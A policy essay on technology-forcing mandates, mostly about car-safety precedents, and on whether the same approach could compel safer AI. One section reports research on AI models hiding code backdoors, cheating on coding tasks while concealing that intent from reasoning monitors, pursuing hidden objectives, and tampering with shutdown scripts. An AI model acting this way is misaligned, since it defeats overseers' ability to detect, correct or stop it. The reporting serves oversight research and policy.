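# Technology-Forcing Regulation and Mandated Safety Equipment as Precedents for Compelling Safer AI

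## What technology forcing is and what it would mean for AI

Technology forcing means legally requiring a result that existing technology cannot deliver, so that an industry has to develop the means. The best-known case is the American Clean Air Act of 1970, which set limits on car exhaust that no car on sale could meet. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) describes the strategy as a way for regulators to "internalise external costs", which means making producers and buyers pay for costs, such as those of smog, that fall on people who neither made nor bought the product.

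The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines technology forcing more narrowly than Gerard and Lave do. It adds a deadline and requires that somebody has already shown the technology to be feasible in an experiment or a pilot. Gerard and Lave's definition therefore includes laws that demand something nobody has built, while the Council's is limited to laws that push a technology from prototype to mass production.

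American officials were slow to accept even the milder version. In the 1950s a Los Angeles County supervisor, Kenneth Hahn, wanted to require emission-control devices on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers told him that such a rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on the market. By 1970 Senator Edmund Muskie, the Clean Air Act's chief sponsor in the Senate, said that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

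One gentler alternative to technology forcing is a codifying mandate, which requires every firm to do what some or most firms already do. European governments long regulated car exhaust in roughly this way. According to the National Research Council, they required new controls only after those controls had succeeded in the American market. This approach lets regulators inspect a technology in use before requiring it, but someone else has to adopt it first.

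Liability lets a firm choose its own design but makes it pay for the harm its product causes. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues in *Slippery slop* that product liability and negligence law already cover AI companies, and plaintiffs have filed a number of such suits. The usual complaint is that liability arrives late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, calls litigation reactive and piecemeal. Its example is the Morris worm, a program that infected 5 to 10 per cent of all internet-connected machines within a day in 1988. A court convicted the student who wrote it, but the weaknesses he had exploited remained.

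Governments can also use money to steer technology. In Equitable Growth's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016), the historian of technology Ann Johnson lists research funding, tax incentives and government purchasing alongside technology forcing. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, wants the United States to use tax credits and government purchasing to promote AI safety, partly because he sees little political support for mandates. His model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which drew additional spending by rich pharmaceutical companies towards rare diseases. The main difficulty, which he concedes, is distinguishing safety research from ordinary product development. Scores on many AI safety tests rise as models become more capable in general, so a tax credit for safety could pay for capability improvements instead.

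### Standards for results and standards for devices

A mandate can be a performance standard or a design standard. A performance standard requires a measured result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, the limits that followed from the Clean Air Act allowed cars to emit at most 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. A design standard prescribes a particular device or method. In 1968, for example, the American government required seat belts in all new cars.

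Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, point out that regulators can force technology with either performance standards or design standards. A regulator can demand a level of performance that nobody reaches today, or name a half-developed device and require firms to finish it. A performance standard lets firms look for the cheapest way to comply, while a design standard relies more on the regulator's judgement, because every firm must use the chosen device even if it is a bad choice. In practice the two overlap, because regulators often base the required performance on a prototype they have seen, and then only devices developed from that prototype can meet the standard.

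A performance standard also needs a measurement that stands in for the harm. Grams of pollutant per mile worked reasonably well for smog. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that AI has no comparable measurement, and that recent American and European rules wrongly presume that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) can validate an AI system's safety as crash tests validate a car's. If they are right, a regulator of AI may have to prescribe methods because it cannot measure results, before anyone is sure which methods work.

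### Why a firm may refuse alone what it would accept together

In 1970 Phil Myers, then president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote that a consumer "will not voluntarily pay extra for a car with emissions control", even if society needed such cars. The buyer would pay the whole cost and get almost none of the benefit. Safety equipment that protects the buyer should be easier to sell, but Arbel recounts that Ford gained no edge by offering seat belts for an extra $9 in its 1956 safety campaign. Robert McNamara, a Ford executive, championed the campaign, and Henry Ford II reportedly grumbled that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Volvo later built a brand on safety, so safety can sell, but a manager who has to decide this year cannot count on the same success.

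A small example with invented numbers shows the structure. Firms A and B sell competing products, and a safer way of making them costs each firm 2 in profit. If only one firm adopts it, that firm also loses 8 because customers move to its cheaper rival, for a total loss of 10. Suppose the rival picks up the whole 8. Measured against the profits both firms earn today, the outcomes are:

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
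|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A −2, B −2 | A −10, B +8 |
| **A does not adopt** | A +8, B −10 | A 0, B 0 |

If B holds out, A gets 0 by holding out too and −10 by adopting. If B adopts, A gets +8 by holding out and −2 by adopting. A therefore does better by 10 if it holds out, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so neither firm adopts.

A mandate changes this by penalizing firms that hold out. The expected penalty has to exceed 10, so if the regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 20. Both firms then adopt, and each loses 2. Neither loses customers to the other, which was most of the loss each had feared. A subsidy could produce the same result, but the government would have to offer each firm more than 10, or over 20 in all, for a change that costs the two firms a total of 4.

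The mandate benefits the people whom the unsafe product would have harmed, but it does not make the firms richer. On profit alone, both firms prefer today's 0 to −2, so we should expect them to lobby against the law even though they could tolerate it. They may want the law if they care about safety themselves, for example because an accident at either firm would ruin the reputation of both. Suppose each firm's adoption is worth 2.5 to A and 2.5 to B. If both adopt, each gains 3 (a benefit of 5, less the cost of 2). A firm that adopts alone still ends up 7.5 worse off, so it can sincerely ask for a law and still refuse to adopt first.

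A third firm, C, may sell to the same customers from outside the law's reach. A and B then no longer need to fear losing customers to each other, but both could lose them to C, as A could once lose them to B. If C's product is a good substitute, A and B could each lose close to 10 again, with C gaining up to 16. If C is small or its product is clearly worse, their losses stay near 2. In either case, C's product is as unsafe as before. Economists use the word "leakage" for the movement of production, sales or use to places where a rule does not apply.

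C's advantage depends largely on whether the law applies where a product is made or where it is sold. American exhaust standards apply to sales, so a manufacturer must certify a car before selling it in the country, wherever the factory is. Under a rule like this, C must comply to reach American buyers and keeps its advantage only in other markets.

Voluntary agreements do not bind companies that decline to sign them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, makes this point about AI in remarks to *Fortune*, reported in The News International's *Microsoft president reveals a surprising gap in AI regulation*. He welcomes a recent White House pledge by large technology firms to accept independent audits, but says such pledges are no longer sufficient because the less responsible companies are the ones to worry about.

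### Frontier AI and the alignment tax

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These are foundation models, which developers train at great expense on very large amounts of data and which then power many applications. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a programmer who tells an AI system to make software pass its tests wants the software to work, but a poorly aligned system may alter the tests instead of fixing the software.

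The alignment tax is what a developer gives up in money, capability or time by making a system safer. It might take the form of extra computing power in training, slower answers, tasks the model no longer performs well, or months of checking before release. It is the 2 in the example above, and it isn't guaranteed to be small. A developer that bears it alone also risks the other 8, since its customers can switch to a rival's model. Bommasani and colleagues likewise note that competitive pressure may discourage developers from taking part in safety frameworks.

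Suppose research produced a safer but more expensive way to build frontier AI, and developers didn't use it because they feared falling behind their competitors. The kind of law that could make them use it would depend on how developed the method was. If one large developer already used it, a codifying mandate would be enough. If it worked on small models but nobody had tried it at full scale, the rule would be technology forcing in the National Research Council's sense. If the method were still only a hope, legislators would be in Muskie's position in 1970, setting a requirement before the technology to meet it existed.

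Current American law attempts none of these. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI statutes, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the state's bill, SB 53, "very light-touch". Disclosure rules like these can reveal how a developer builds its models, but they do not require it to build them differently.

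Proposals have gone further. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) raised the possibility of mandates enforced by a supervisory authority, and of licences to deploy or even develop frontier models. In mid-2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for binding regulation like that for cars, aircraft and drugs. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) treats his call with suspicion, arguing that AI companies favour regulation as long as they have designed it.

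### The precedents, and the seat belt in particular

Congress demanded a 90 per cent cut in car emissions without knowing how manufacturers would achieve it, which led them to fit most new American cars in 1975 with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. The federal government issued an airbag mandate in the same years, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly two decades. Restrictions on chlorofluorocarbons, the spray-can and refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, led manufacturers to develop substitutes, some of them cheaper than the originals.

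Writers on AI more often cite the seat belt. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) uses it in a reply to the investor Marc Andreessen, who has compared resistance to AI with the British laws that once made a man with a red flag walk ahead of motor vehicles. The piece argues that Britain later tried having no speed limit, and that deaths fell once governments regulated seriously.

The California report, by Bommasani and colleagues, makes the fullest use of the precedent, describing how seat belts slowly gained acceptance. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the federal government required belts in new cars in 1968 despite the industry's opposition. As late as 1984, a *Washington Post* poll found 65 per cent of Americans against mandatory seat belt laws. The report cites a federal estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past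 four decades. It argues that there was no need to choose between safety and innovation, because belts did not stop cars from carrying people, make American manufacturers less competitive, or price buyers out of the market.

According to the report, the comparison weakens in three ways. AI changes many times faster than cars did, so there is no time for a debate lasting decades. A government can enforce a seat belt rule within its own territory, but computing technology crosses borders, which is the problem of firm C again. Drivers can reduce their own risk by buckling up, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society.

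That last difference arguably strengthens the case for a mandate. When buyers cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer product, the market is less likely to reward careful firms. AI then begins to resemble car exhaust, which mostly harms people other than the buyer, more than it resembles seat belts.

The rest of the analogy depends on the belt leaving the car as useful as before. That condition would fail for AI if there were an alignment tax that reduced capability. It failed for cars with the emission controls of 1968 to 1974, before the catalytic converter, which made cars drive worse and burn more fuel. The National Research Council notes that this encouraged tampering with the controls. Even a device without such drawbacks helps only if people use it. By 1970 at least three-quarters of American vehicles had belts, but Lee and colleagues report that only 25 to 30 per cent of motorists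 were known to wear them.

The seat belt rule was also a codifying mandate. By 1968 Volvo had been fitting three-point belts for nine years, and regulators could examine them in cars already on sale. Arbel, who admires the Volvo story, writes that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the three-point belt.

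## Judging whether the safer technology is close enough to require

Regulators had nine years to watch the seat belt in use, but they rarely get that long with a safety device. If they wait until a safer technology is on sale, they give up the chance to force companies to develop it. But if they act on a prototype, they may require something that fails outside the laboratory. Five American mandates came too early, at least for the timetables they set, and they went wrong in different ways.

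### Antilock brakes for trucks

In June 1970 federal regulators proposed requiring heavy trucks with air brakes to stop from 60 miles per hour within 217 feet, without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking any wheel for more than a moment. They set a deadline of January 1972. The fullest account of what followed is in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a challenge by a truck maker and two trade associations.

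This was written as a performance standard, but most manufacturers could meet it only with much stronger brakes and an antilock device. The device is a small computer on each axle that senses when a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which ran the programme, denied that it was requiring antilock, but the court concluded that it was.

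Antilock devices already worked on some cars and aircraft, and some trucks easily met the standard's stopping distances. NHTSA called those distances "well within the state of the art", but it still relaxed them several times and postponed the deadline. The standard did not take effect for trucks until March 1975.

Serious problems began with mass production. One manufacturer had to introduce 40,000 new part numbers. Radio interference made some brakes fail without warning. Drivers disconnected warning lights that would not stop flashing, and Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses when they arrived. Consolidated Freightways, a trucking company, checked some of its trailers and found 65 per cent of the antilock devices malfunctioning. General Motors found 59 per cent out of action in its own check. These samples were small, as the court acknowledged. But a failed device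 left the driver with overpowered front brakes, which could make the truck more dangerous than an older one.

NHTSA's limited testing seems to have decided the case. Before the deadline, it had done no reliability testing of vehicles with the new parts, apart from an earlier study that left out stops at higher speeds. In the summer of 1975, it tested three tractor-trailers. The judges struck down the 60-mph stopping distances and suspended the antilock requirement until NHTSA had better evidence that such trucks were safe in use. They also faulted the test because a track's slipperiness changes with time and wear, so a manufacturer whose truck passed on its own track could not be sure it would pass on NHTSA's. In *FMVSS INTERPRETATION*, Levin (1978) told a trailer maker on NHTSA's behalf that the rest of the standard still stood.

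When the rule was suspended for two weeks in January 1976, truck makers immediately began building trucks without antilock, whose cost had held down sales, according to Commercial Motor's *Chaos in USA*. After the 1978 ruling, the American antilock supply industry collapsed. One supplier, A-C Sparkplug, went from about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984, according to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995), the rule that restored the antilock requirement.

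By then NHTSA had much better evidence. It had studied fleets in Europe and Australia, where hauliers were already using antilock, and had followed 200 antilock-equipped tractors in American service for two years, during which nineteen components failed. A trial like that in 1973 would probably have exposed many of the faults before the equipment was on thousands of trucks. The 1995 rule, which applied to tractors from March 1997, openly required antilock, whereas the earlier rule had nominally left the method open. It defined the kind of antilock system NHTSA wanted and added one braking test for tractors, on a slippery curve, because testing every combination of load, speed and road surface would have been impractical.

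### Sensors for drunk drivers

In November 2021 Congress gave NHTSA three years to issue a rule requiring new cars to detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. The detection must be passive, meaning the driver doesn't have to do anything. Ignition locks that require a breath test already work for convicted drunk drivers, but they are not passive. NHTSA and a non-profit partner had been developing breath and touch sensors for a passive version since 2008.

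In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver at or over the legal alcohol limit. But NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, says that no car in production can passively measure alcohol at that limit, and that error rates near the limit remain unacceptably high.

Its figures show why accuracy matters so much. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year and, by one federal estimate, drove drunk 127 million times in 2020. If each of those episodes was one trip, a sensor that was right 99.9 per cent of the time for both drunk and sober drivers would correctly stop almost all of the 127 million drunk trips, but also about 227 million sober ones. Nearly two in three of the drivers it stopped would be sober. NHTSA expects fewer errors at that accuracy, "millions to tens of millions" a year, but doesn't show its calculation.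 It knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to 99.9 per cent.

There is also no settled test. NHTSA has built a prototype machine that imitates a drunk person's breath, but no production car has a sensor to try it on. By late October 2026 the agency had not proposed a rule, according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the mandate. The law allows an extension of up to three years, which would run out in November 2027. Congress has kept the mandate, and in 2026 the House voted down an amendment that would have cut off its funding, as the Vietnamese news site Soha reports in *Công nghệ chống lái xe khi say rượu*.

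Suppliers are developing the technology in the meantime. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) from Mothers Against Drunk Driving links to announcements from Magna, which has shown a system for preventing impaired driving, and Smart Eye, which has won an order from a Japanese carmaker that includes alcohol detection. The main drawback of the early mandate so far has been delay. Unlike the truck standard, the mandate binds no manufacturer until NHTSA can write a rule that is practicable and has an objective test.

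### Cellulosic fuel and smart guns

The energy act of 2007 required refiners to blend rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from stalks, wood and grasses instead of grain. The requirement rose from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 500 million in 2012 and 16 billion in 2022. In 2007, American producers had pilot plants and plans for larger ones. The act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut each year's figure to the volume it expected to be available, and for 2012 the agency cut 500 million gallons to under 9 million. Even that was optimistic, since refiners had been unable to buy any qualifying fuel in the previous two years.

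In *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013), a federal appeals court threw out the 2012 figure because the EPA had deliberately made an optimistic forecast to encourage producers, when the act called for a neutral one. The judges also distinguished the scheme from ordinary technology forcing, in which a carmaker, for example, can do the research needed to meet an exhaust standard. Here, refiners had to pay when fuel producers failed, even though they could not make the producers' plants succeed.

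New Jersey's 2002 smart-gun law tied its deadline to when the product went on sale rather than to a fixed date. A smart gun fires only for an authorised user, and at the time only prototypes existed. Once the state's attorney general confirmed that a smart gun was on sale anywhere in the United States, New Jersey dealers would have three years before smart guns became the only handguns they could sell.

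New Jersey's restriction was to take effect only after a smart gun went on sale in any state, as proof that the product existed, so everyone who opposed the restriction had a reason to prevent the first sale. In 2014 dealers in California and Maryland were preparing to stock the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that fired only near a matching wristwatch. Gun owners protested, the Maryland dealer received death threats, and both dealers backed out. In 2019 New Jersey repealed the restriction and instead required dealers to stock at least one smart gun once a state commission had approved a model.

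An AI law could have the same problem. If a burdensome duty took effect as soon as any developer demonstrated a safety method, a developer could avoid the duty by not demonstrating the method.

### California's zero-emission cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, required that 2 per cent of the cars the seven largest carmakers sold in the state in 1998 have no exhaust emissions. The share was to reach 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. General Motors had shown a working electric prototype, the Impact, in January 1990. Its weak point was the battery, which was heavy and stored little energy.

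The mandate failed to meet its timetable. In 1996, after an expert panel concluded that suitable batteries would not be ready, the board dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. It later let carmakers meet most of the remaining requirements with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. General Motors leased out roughly 1,100 electric cars, took them back and crushed most of them.

The mandate's defenders point out that it pushed carmakers to do engineering work on electric drive that they would otherwise have put off, and that it gave hybrids a regulatory value. It also created a market in credits, where a company that sold more clean cars than required could sell its extra credits to rivals. Tesla made about $68 million from such credits in the first quarter of 2013, its first profitable quarter, when its profit was about $11 million.

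Sceptics can answer that makers of laptops and phones did more to improve batteries than California did, and that Toyota launched its first hybrid in Japan, where the mandate did not apply. Nobody can know what would have happened without the rule. The board was probably right about the general direction of the technology, though badly wrong to expect it by 1998. It could recover from that mistake by revising the rule, because a missed sales quota puts no dangerous vehicle on the road.

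### A readiness test

Lee and colleagues write that regulators who force a technology must judge both the technology and the industry's ability to innovate. The five mandates suggest four things to look for: a working prototype, an agreed measure of success, a route to mass use, and capable suppliers outside the regulated firms. For each mandate, the table shows the status of all four when the rule was written or, for truck brakes, when it took effect.

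| | Prototype | Agreed measure | Route to mass use | Outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truck antilock, 1975** | Yes | Disputed | No: faults in volume production | Yes |
| **Cellulosic fuel, 2007** | Pilot plants | Yes: gallons | No | Yes, but refiners had no substitute for them |
| **Smart guns, 2002** | Yes | Weak | No: dealers feared stocking them | Few |
| **Zero-emission cars, 1990** | Yes | Yes: no exhaust | No: batteries | Weak in batteries |
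| **Drunk-driver sensors, 2021** | Partial | No | No | Yes, still developing |

All five cases had at least a partial prototype, so a regulator can learn little from a prototype alone. They all lacked a route to mass use, which is also the hardest thing to judge in advance, because faults may appear only once factories make the product in volume and ordinary people use it.

Regulated firms know the most about the technology, but they have a reason to call it impossible. A regulator can check their claims against those of outside suppliers, who hope to sell the device and so have a reason to call it feasible. But the regulator cannot simply believe the suppliers either. In 1974 NHTSA dismissed complaints about truck antilock systems partly because its inquiries among the systems' manufacturers had found a low malfunction rate.

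A regulator who insisted on all four conditions would never force any technology. In 1970 the catalytic converter had no proven route to mass use either. Regulators should instead use a missing condition to decide what the rule should contain. If there is no way to measure the result, the rule can't require it, so the government has to pay to develop a measure or else prescribe a method. If there is no proven route to mass use, the rule needs to allow time for development, include field trials and provide a way to postpone the deadline. How much risk to take depends on what happens if the technology fails. A brake that might not work calls for more caution than a sales quota that might not be met.

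### How ready the AI safety technologies are

In April 2026 Arbel named red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and using models to audit other models' behaviour as reasonable candidates for AI safety standards. More specific technologies vary widely in maturity.

Monitoring AI agents is probably the closest to ready. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, such as running programs or sending messages, and a monitor is a second system that reads what the agent does and can stop it or call a person. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested the idea in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4, then a leading model, try to hide backdoors in its solutions to programming problems. GPT-3.5, a weaker model they trusted more, rated how suspicious each solution looked, and experts reviewed a limited number of the most suspicious ones. This caught many more backdoors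 than simple baselines while keeping much of GPT-4's usefulness.

A regulator could measure such a monitor by the share of planted attacks it catches at a given rate of false alarms. Developers can add a monitor without retraining the model, and outside firms can build one. But as with the alcohol sensor, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. If an agent misbehaves in one action out of 10,000, a monitor that is right 99.9 per cent of the time raises about ten false alarms for each real one.

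Containment means running the agent in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and other systems. Sandboxes are ordinary software, but nobody can certify one permanently, because a more capable agent may find a hole that its predecessor missed. A containment rule would need to have people test the sandbox again for every new model by trying to break out of it.

Many models already write out steps of reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read them. In 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor with access to this reasoning caught a model cheating on coding tasks far more often than one that saw only its actions. When they penalised the model for expressing the intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing the intention down. The written reasoning can also be incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) slipped hints into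 test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. There is still no agreed measure of how faithful the reasoning is. Because readable reasoning is already common but training can undermine it, a law would need to protect it more than force its adoption, perhaps by barring developers from training a model to make its reasoning look harmless.

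Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. The best evidence that their methods could support an audit comes from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, using interpretability among other methods. The fourth team could only query the model from outside, and failed. So a prototype audit exists, and auditors outside the developers could use it if the law gave them access. But the experimenters had planted the flaw, and nobody yet knows how reassuring it is when an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing.

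A shutdown mechanism is simple when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut the power or revoke access. However, an agent might interfere with the mechanism. Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in 2025 that some OpenAI models had tampered with a script meant to shut them down mid-task, in some trials even after being told to allow it. Engineers can address this risk by putting the switch where the agent has no access, and a regulator could time how long a developer takes to stop every running copy. Tests of the agent's own behaviour are less conclusive, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot switch off copies that other people hold.

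Mathematical guarantees are the furthest away. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. Frontier models are vastly larger, and size may not be the main obstacle, because someone would also have to define mathematically what counts as safe for a system that answers almost any request. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a research programme that would combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes and a program that checks proofs. A law requiring such proofs for frontier models by a fixed date would resemble the cellulosic fuel schedule.

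On this evidence, a legislature could already require monitoring and a timed shutdown procedure for agents that run on a developer's own servers, if it also required field trials and published error rates. It could also require developers to give outside auditors the access they need for interpretability work, but it has no basis yet for setting a pass mark.

### Paying for progress when the answer is "not yet"

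A government that judges a technology unready can offer a prize for developing it. The *Drunk Driving Prevention and Enforcement Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025, would award at least $45 million to whoever demonstrates a passive alcohol-detection system that is ready for consumers' cars. The bill does not define how accurate a system must be to count as ready, so NHTSA would have to settle the same question that has held up its rule.

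Arbel proposes several kinds of reward for making AI safer. Developers would get tax credits for safety research, which he thinks would change how they divide the money they already have. He cites OpenAI, which publicly committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured at the time to a safety team but, by his account, gave it 1 to 2 per cent. Customers would get a credit of perhaps 10 per cent for using AI services with a safety certificate. Because foreign developers could also qualify, he expects this credit to influence companies that American law does not reach.

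Developers that lead on safety would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Arbel's prizes would offer prestige instead of cash: a public leaderboard, and a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools. He cites the Baldrige award for quality management, which also has no cash prize. An analysis commissioned by the federal standards institute estimated the award's benefits at about 820 times its costs, though that ratio should be treated with some suspicion.

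All of these rewards are vulnerable because safety scores often track general capability. Arbel replies that auditors could check companies' claims, and that developers already have so much reason to invest in capability that diverting a modest safety credit to it would make no economic sense. The second reply misses an easier abuse, which is relabelling work the company was going to do anyway. With a 20 per cent credit, calling $100 million of ordinary reliability work "safety research" would bring in $20 million without changing the research.

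The leaderboard has the same weakness. Arbel argues that a company cannot consistently fake the results needed to top it. But if the scores track capability, the most capable model can rank first without any faking and still be no safer for its level of capability.

Incentives have one clear advantage over a premature mandate. A tax credit for the wrong technology wastes government money, but it doesn't force every company to install that technology. Government purchasing could also produce the evidence a later mandate would need. An agency that bought monitored AI agents for its own work could publish how often the monitors failed, much as NHTSA counted broken components on its 200 trucks.

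## Writing a standard no one can yet meet: the catalytic converter

When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in December 1970, chemical companies had spent years trying to sell catalytic converters to carmakers, but no carmaker had put one on a mass-produced car. Four years later, most new American cars had one. But the industry as a whole met none of the law's original deadlines, and Congress loosened one of the three limits before it took effect.

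### What engineers and regulators knew in 1970

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. In a hot exhaust pipe, platinum or palladium makes carbon monoxide and unburned fuel combine with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Eugene Houdry, a French engineer known for his work in oil refining, built converters on this principle in the 1950s. Jongmin Lee (2013), in *Engineering the Environment*, recounts that the lead in petrol soon ruined them. Refiners had been adding lead since the 1920s, and General Motors owned half of Ethyl, the main lead-additive company, until 1962.

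The carmakers' own engineers had also studied converters. In 1957 a joint industry research group called them the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons from exhaust, according to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history written for the Department of Transportation. The group warned readers not to expect converters on cars any time soon. It also thought that developing a catalyst to withstand lead was more practical than removing lead from petrol, but the opposite proved true.

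California learned in 1964 that it could not rely on carmakers' estimates of when they could fit exhaust controls. A 1963 state law required the controls on new cars within a year of the state certifying that practical, reasonably priced devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit any before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from companies outside the car industry. By August the carmakers said they could fit their own controls on 1966 models. Their systems burned a leaner mixture of fuel and air and changed the spark timing, and all but Chrysler's added an air pump. Dexter notes that only Chrysler's system was cheaper than the suppliers' devices.

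California's trigger worked because the chemical companies wanted the mandate to take effect. They then lost the market to the companies that had said the standard couldn't be met, which gave them little reason to try again. New Jersey's smart-gun law had a similar trigger, but it failed because opponents could prevent the first sale.

In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. The companies settled through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, which forbade them to share research on emission controls. Vinsel writes in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the ban created an "information vacuum" in which nobody knew how far the technology had come.

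### What the 1970 amendments required

The law that the U.S. Congress passed required 1975 models to emit at least 90 per cent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than 1970 models were allowed to emit. It also required 1976 models to emit at least 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides, which the federal government had not yet regulated, than the average the EPA measured from uncontrolled 1971 models. The EPA turned these percentages into limits of 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides.

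These numbers came from estimates of what people could safely breathe, not from what engineers thought they could build. In an August 1970 paper, Delbert Barth, a federal air pollution scientist, worked backwards from air quality goals and concluded that emissions had to fall by 92 to 99 per cent from their 1967 level, depending on the pollutant. Jongmin Lee describes Barth's figures as important guidance for the standards that followed.

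Cars had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. A company that sold cars without the required EPA certificate could be fined up to $10,000 per car, well above the price of most new cars at the time. For 100,000 uncertified cars, the fine could reach $1 billion.

The law also had a suspension clause, a provision that lets a regulator postpone a standard if firms show they cannot meet it in time. The EPA could postpone each deadline once, for a single year, and had 60 days to decide on an application. It had to find all of the following:

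- the delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the company had made "all good faith efforts" to comply;
- the company had established that the necessary technology was not available in time;
- neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information indicated that the technology was available.

A company that won a one-year delay still had to meet interim limits, which the EPA had to set at the greatest degree of emission control achievable with available technology, taking cost into account.

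Two lesser-known provisions also helped. The EPA had to test any emission control system submitted to it and publish the results, so a supplier could have its device officially evaluated without a carmaker's approval. The agency could also restrict fuel additives that would damage emission control devices, including devices that were not yet in general use but soon could be.

### How the converters work

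The converters of 1975 were oxidation catalysts, which turned carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. They needed spare oxygen in the exhaust, which came from a lean fuel mixture or an air pump. They did not remove nitrogen oxides, which engineers reduced mainly by feeding some exhaust back into the engine. This lowered the combustion temperature, so less nitrogen and oxygen combined.

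Removing nitrogen oxides with a catalyst requires the opposite reaction, which strips the oxygen away and leaves harmless nitrogen. The oxygen has to go somewhere, and carbon monoxide will take it:

2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

A three-way catalyst, usually platinum with some rhodium, removes carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides at once, but only when the engine burns close to 14.7 parts of air to one part of petrol by weight. At that ratio there is just enough oxygen to burn all the fuel. With more air, the carbon monoxide reacts with the spare oxygen and most of the nitrogen oxides pass through unchanged. With less air, the nitrogen oxides break down, but too little oxygen is left to oxidise the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons.

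An ordinary carburettor could not hold the mixture that steady while a driver accelerated, braked and climbed hills. The solution was a feedback loop in which a sensor in the exhaust pipe measures the oxygen left after combustion, and an electronic control unit adds fuel if there is too much oxygen and cuts fuel if there is too little. Universal Oil Products, a catalyst maker, proposed a three-way converter in 1973, but it was of little use on the road until the sensor and electronics were good enough.

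Companies outside the car industry developed most of these parts. Engelhard, a precious-metals company, made catalysts, first for oxidation converters and later for Volvo's three-way system. Corning, the glass and ceramics maker, learned to extrude ceramic into a very thin-walled honeycomb that could survive sudden heating and gave the exhaust a large coated surface to flow over. Bosch of Germany supplied the oxygen sensor and fuel injection. General Motors preferred coated ceramic pellets to a honeycomb in its converters.

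Oil companies had little reason to sell unleaded petrol before there were cars that needed it, and carmakers could not fit converters until drivers could buy the fuel. In January 1973 the EPA resolved this by using its power over fuel additives to require larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol by July 1974. Cars with converters had narrow filler necks that the nozzle of a leaded pump would not fit. A separate rule, which the EPA justified on health grounds, scheduled a reduction of lead in petrol generally.

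### Finding out what was possible

Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. The EPA held public hearings for more than two weeks in April. It subpoenaed eight other vehicle manufacturers, along with the makers of catalysts and other devices. According to the later appeals court ruling, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (Judge Leventhal, 1973), the EPA collected data from 500 test vehicles. One met both the hydrocarbon and the carbon monoxide limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles.

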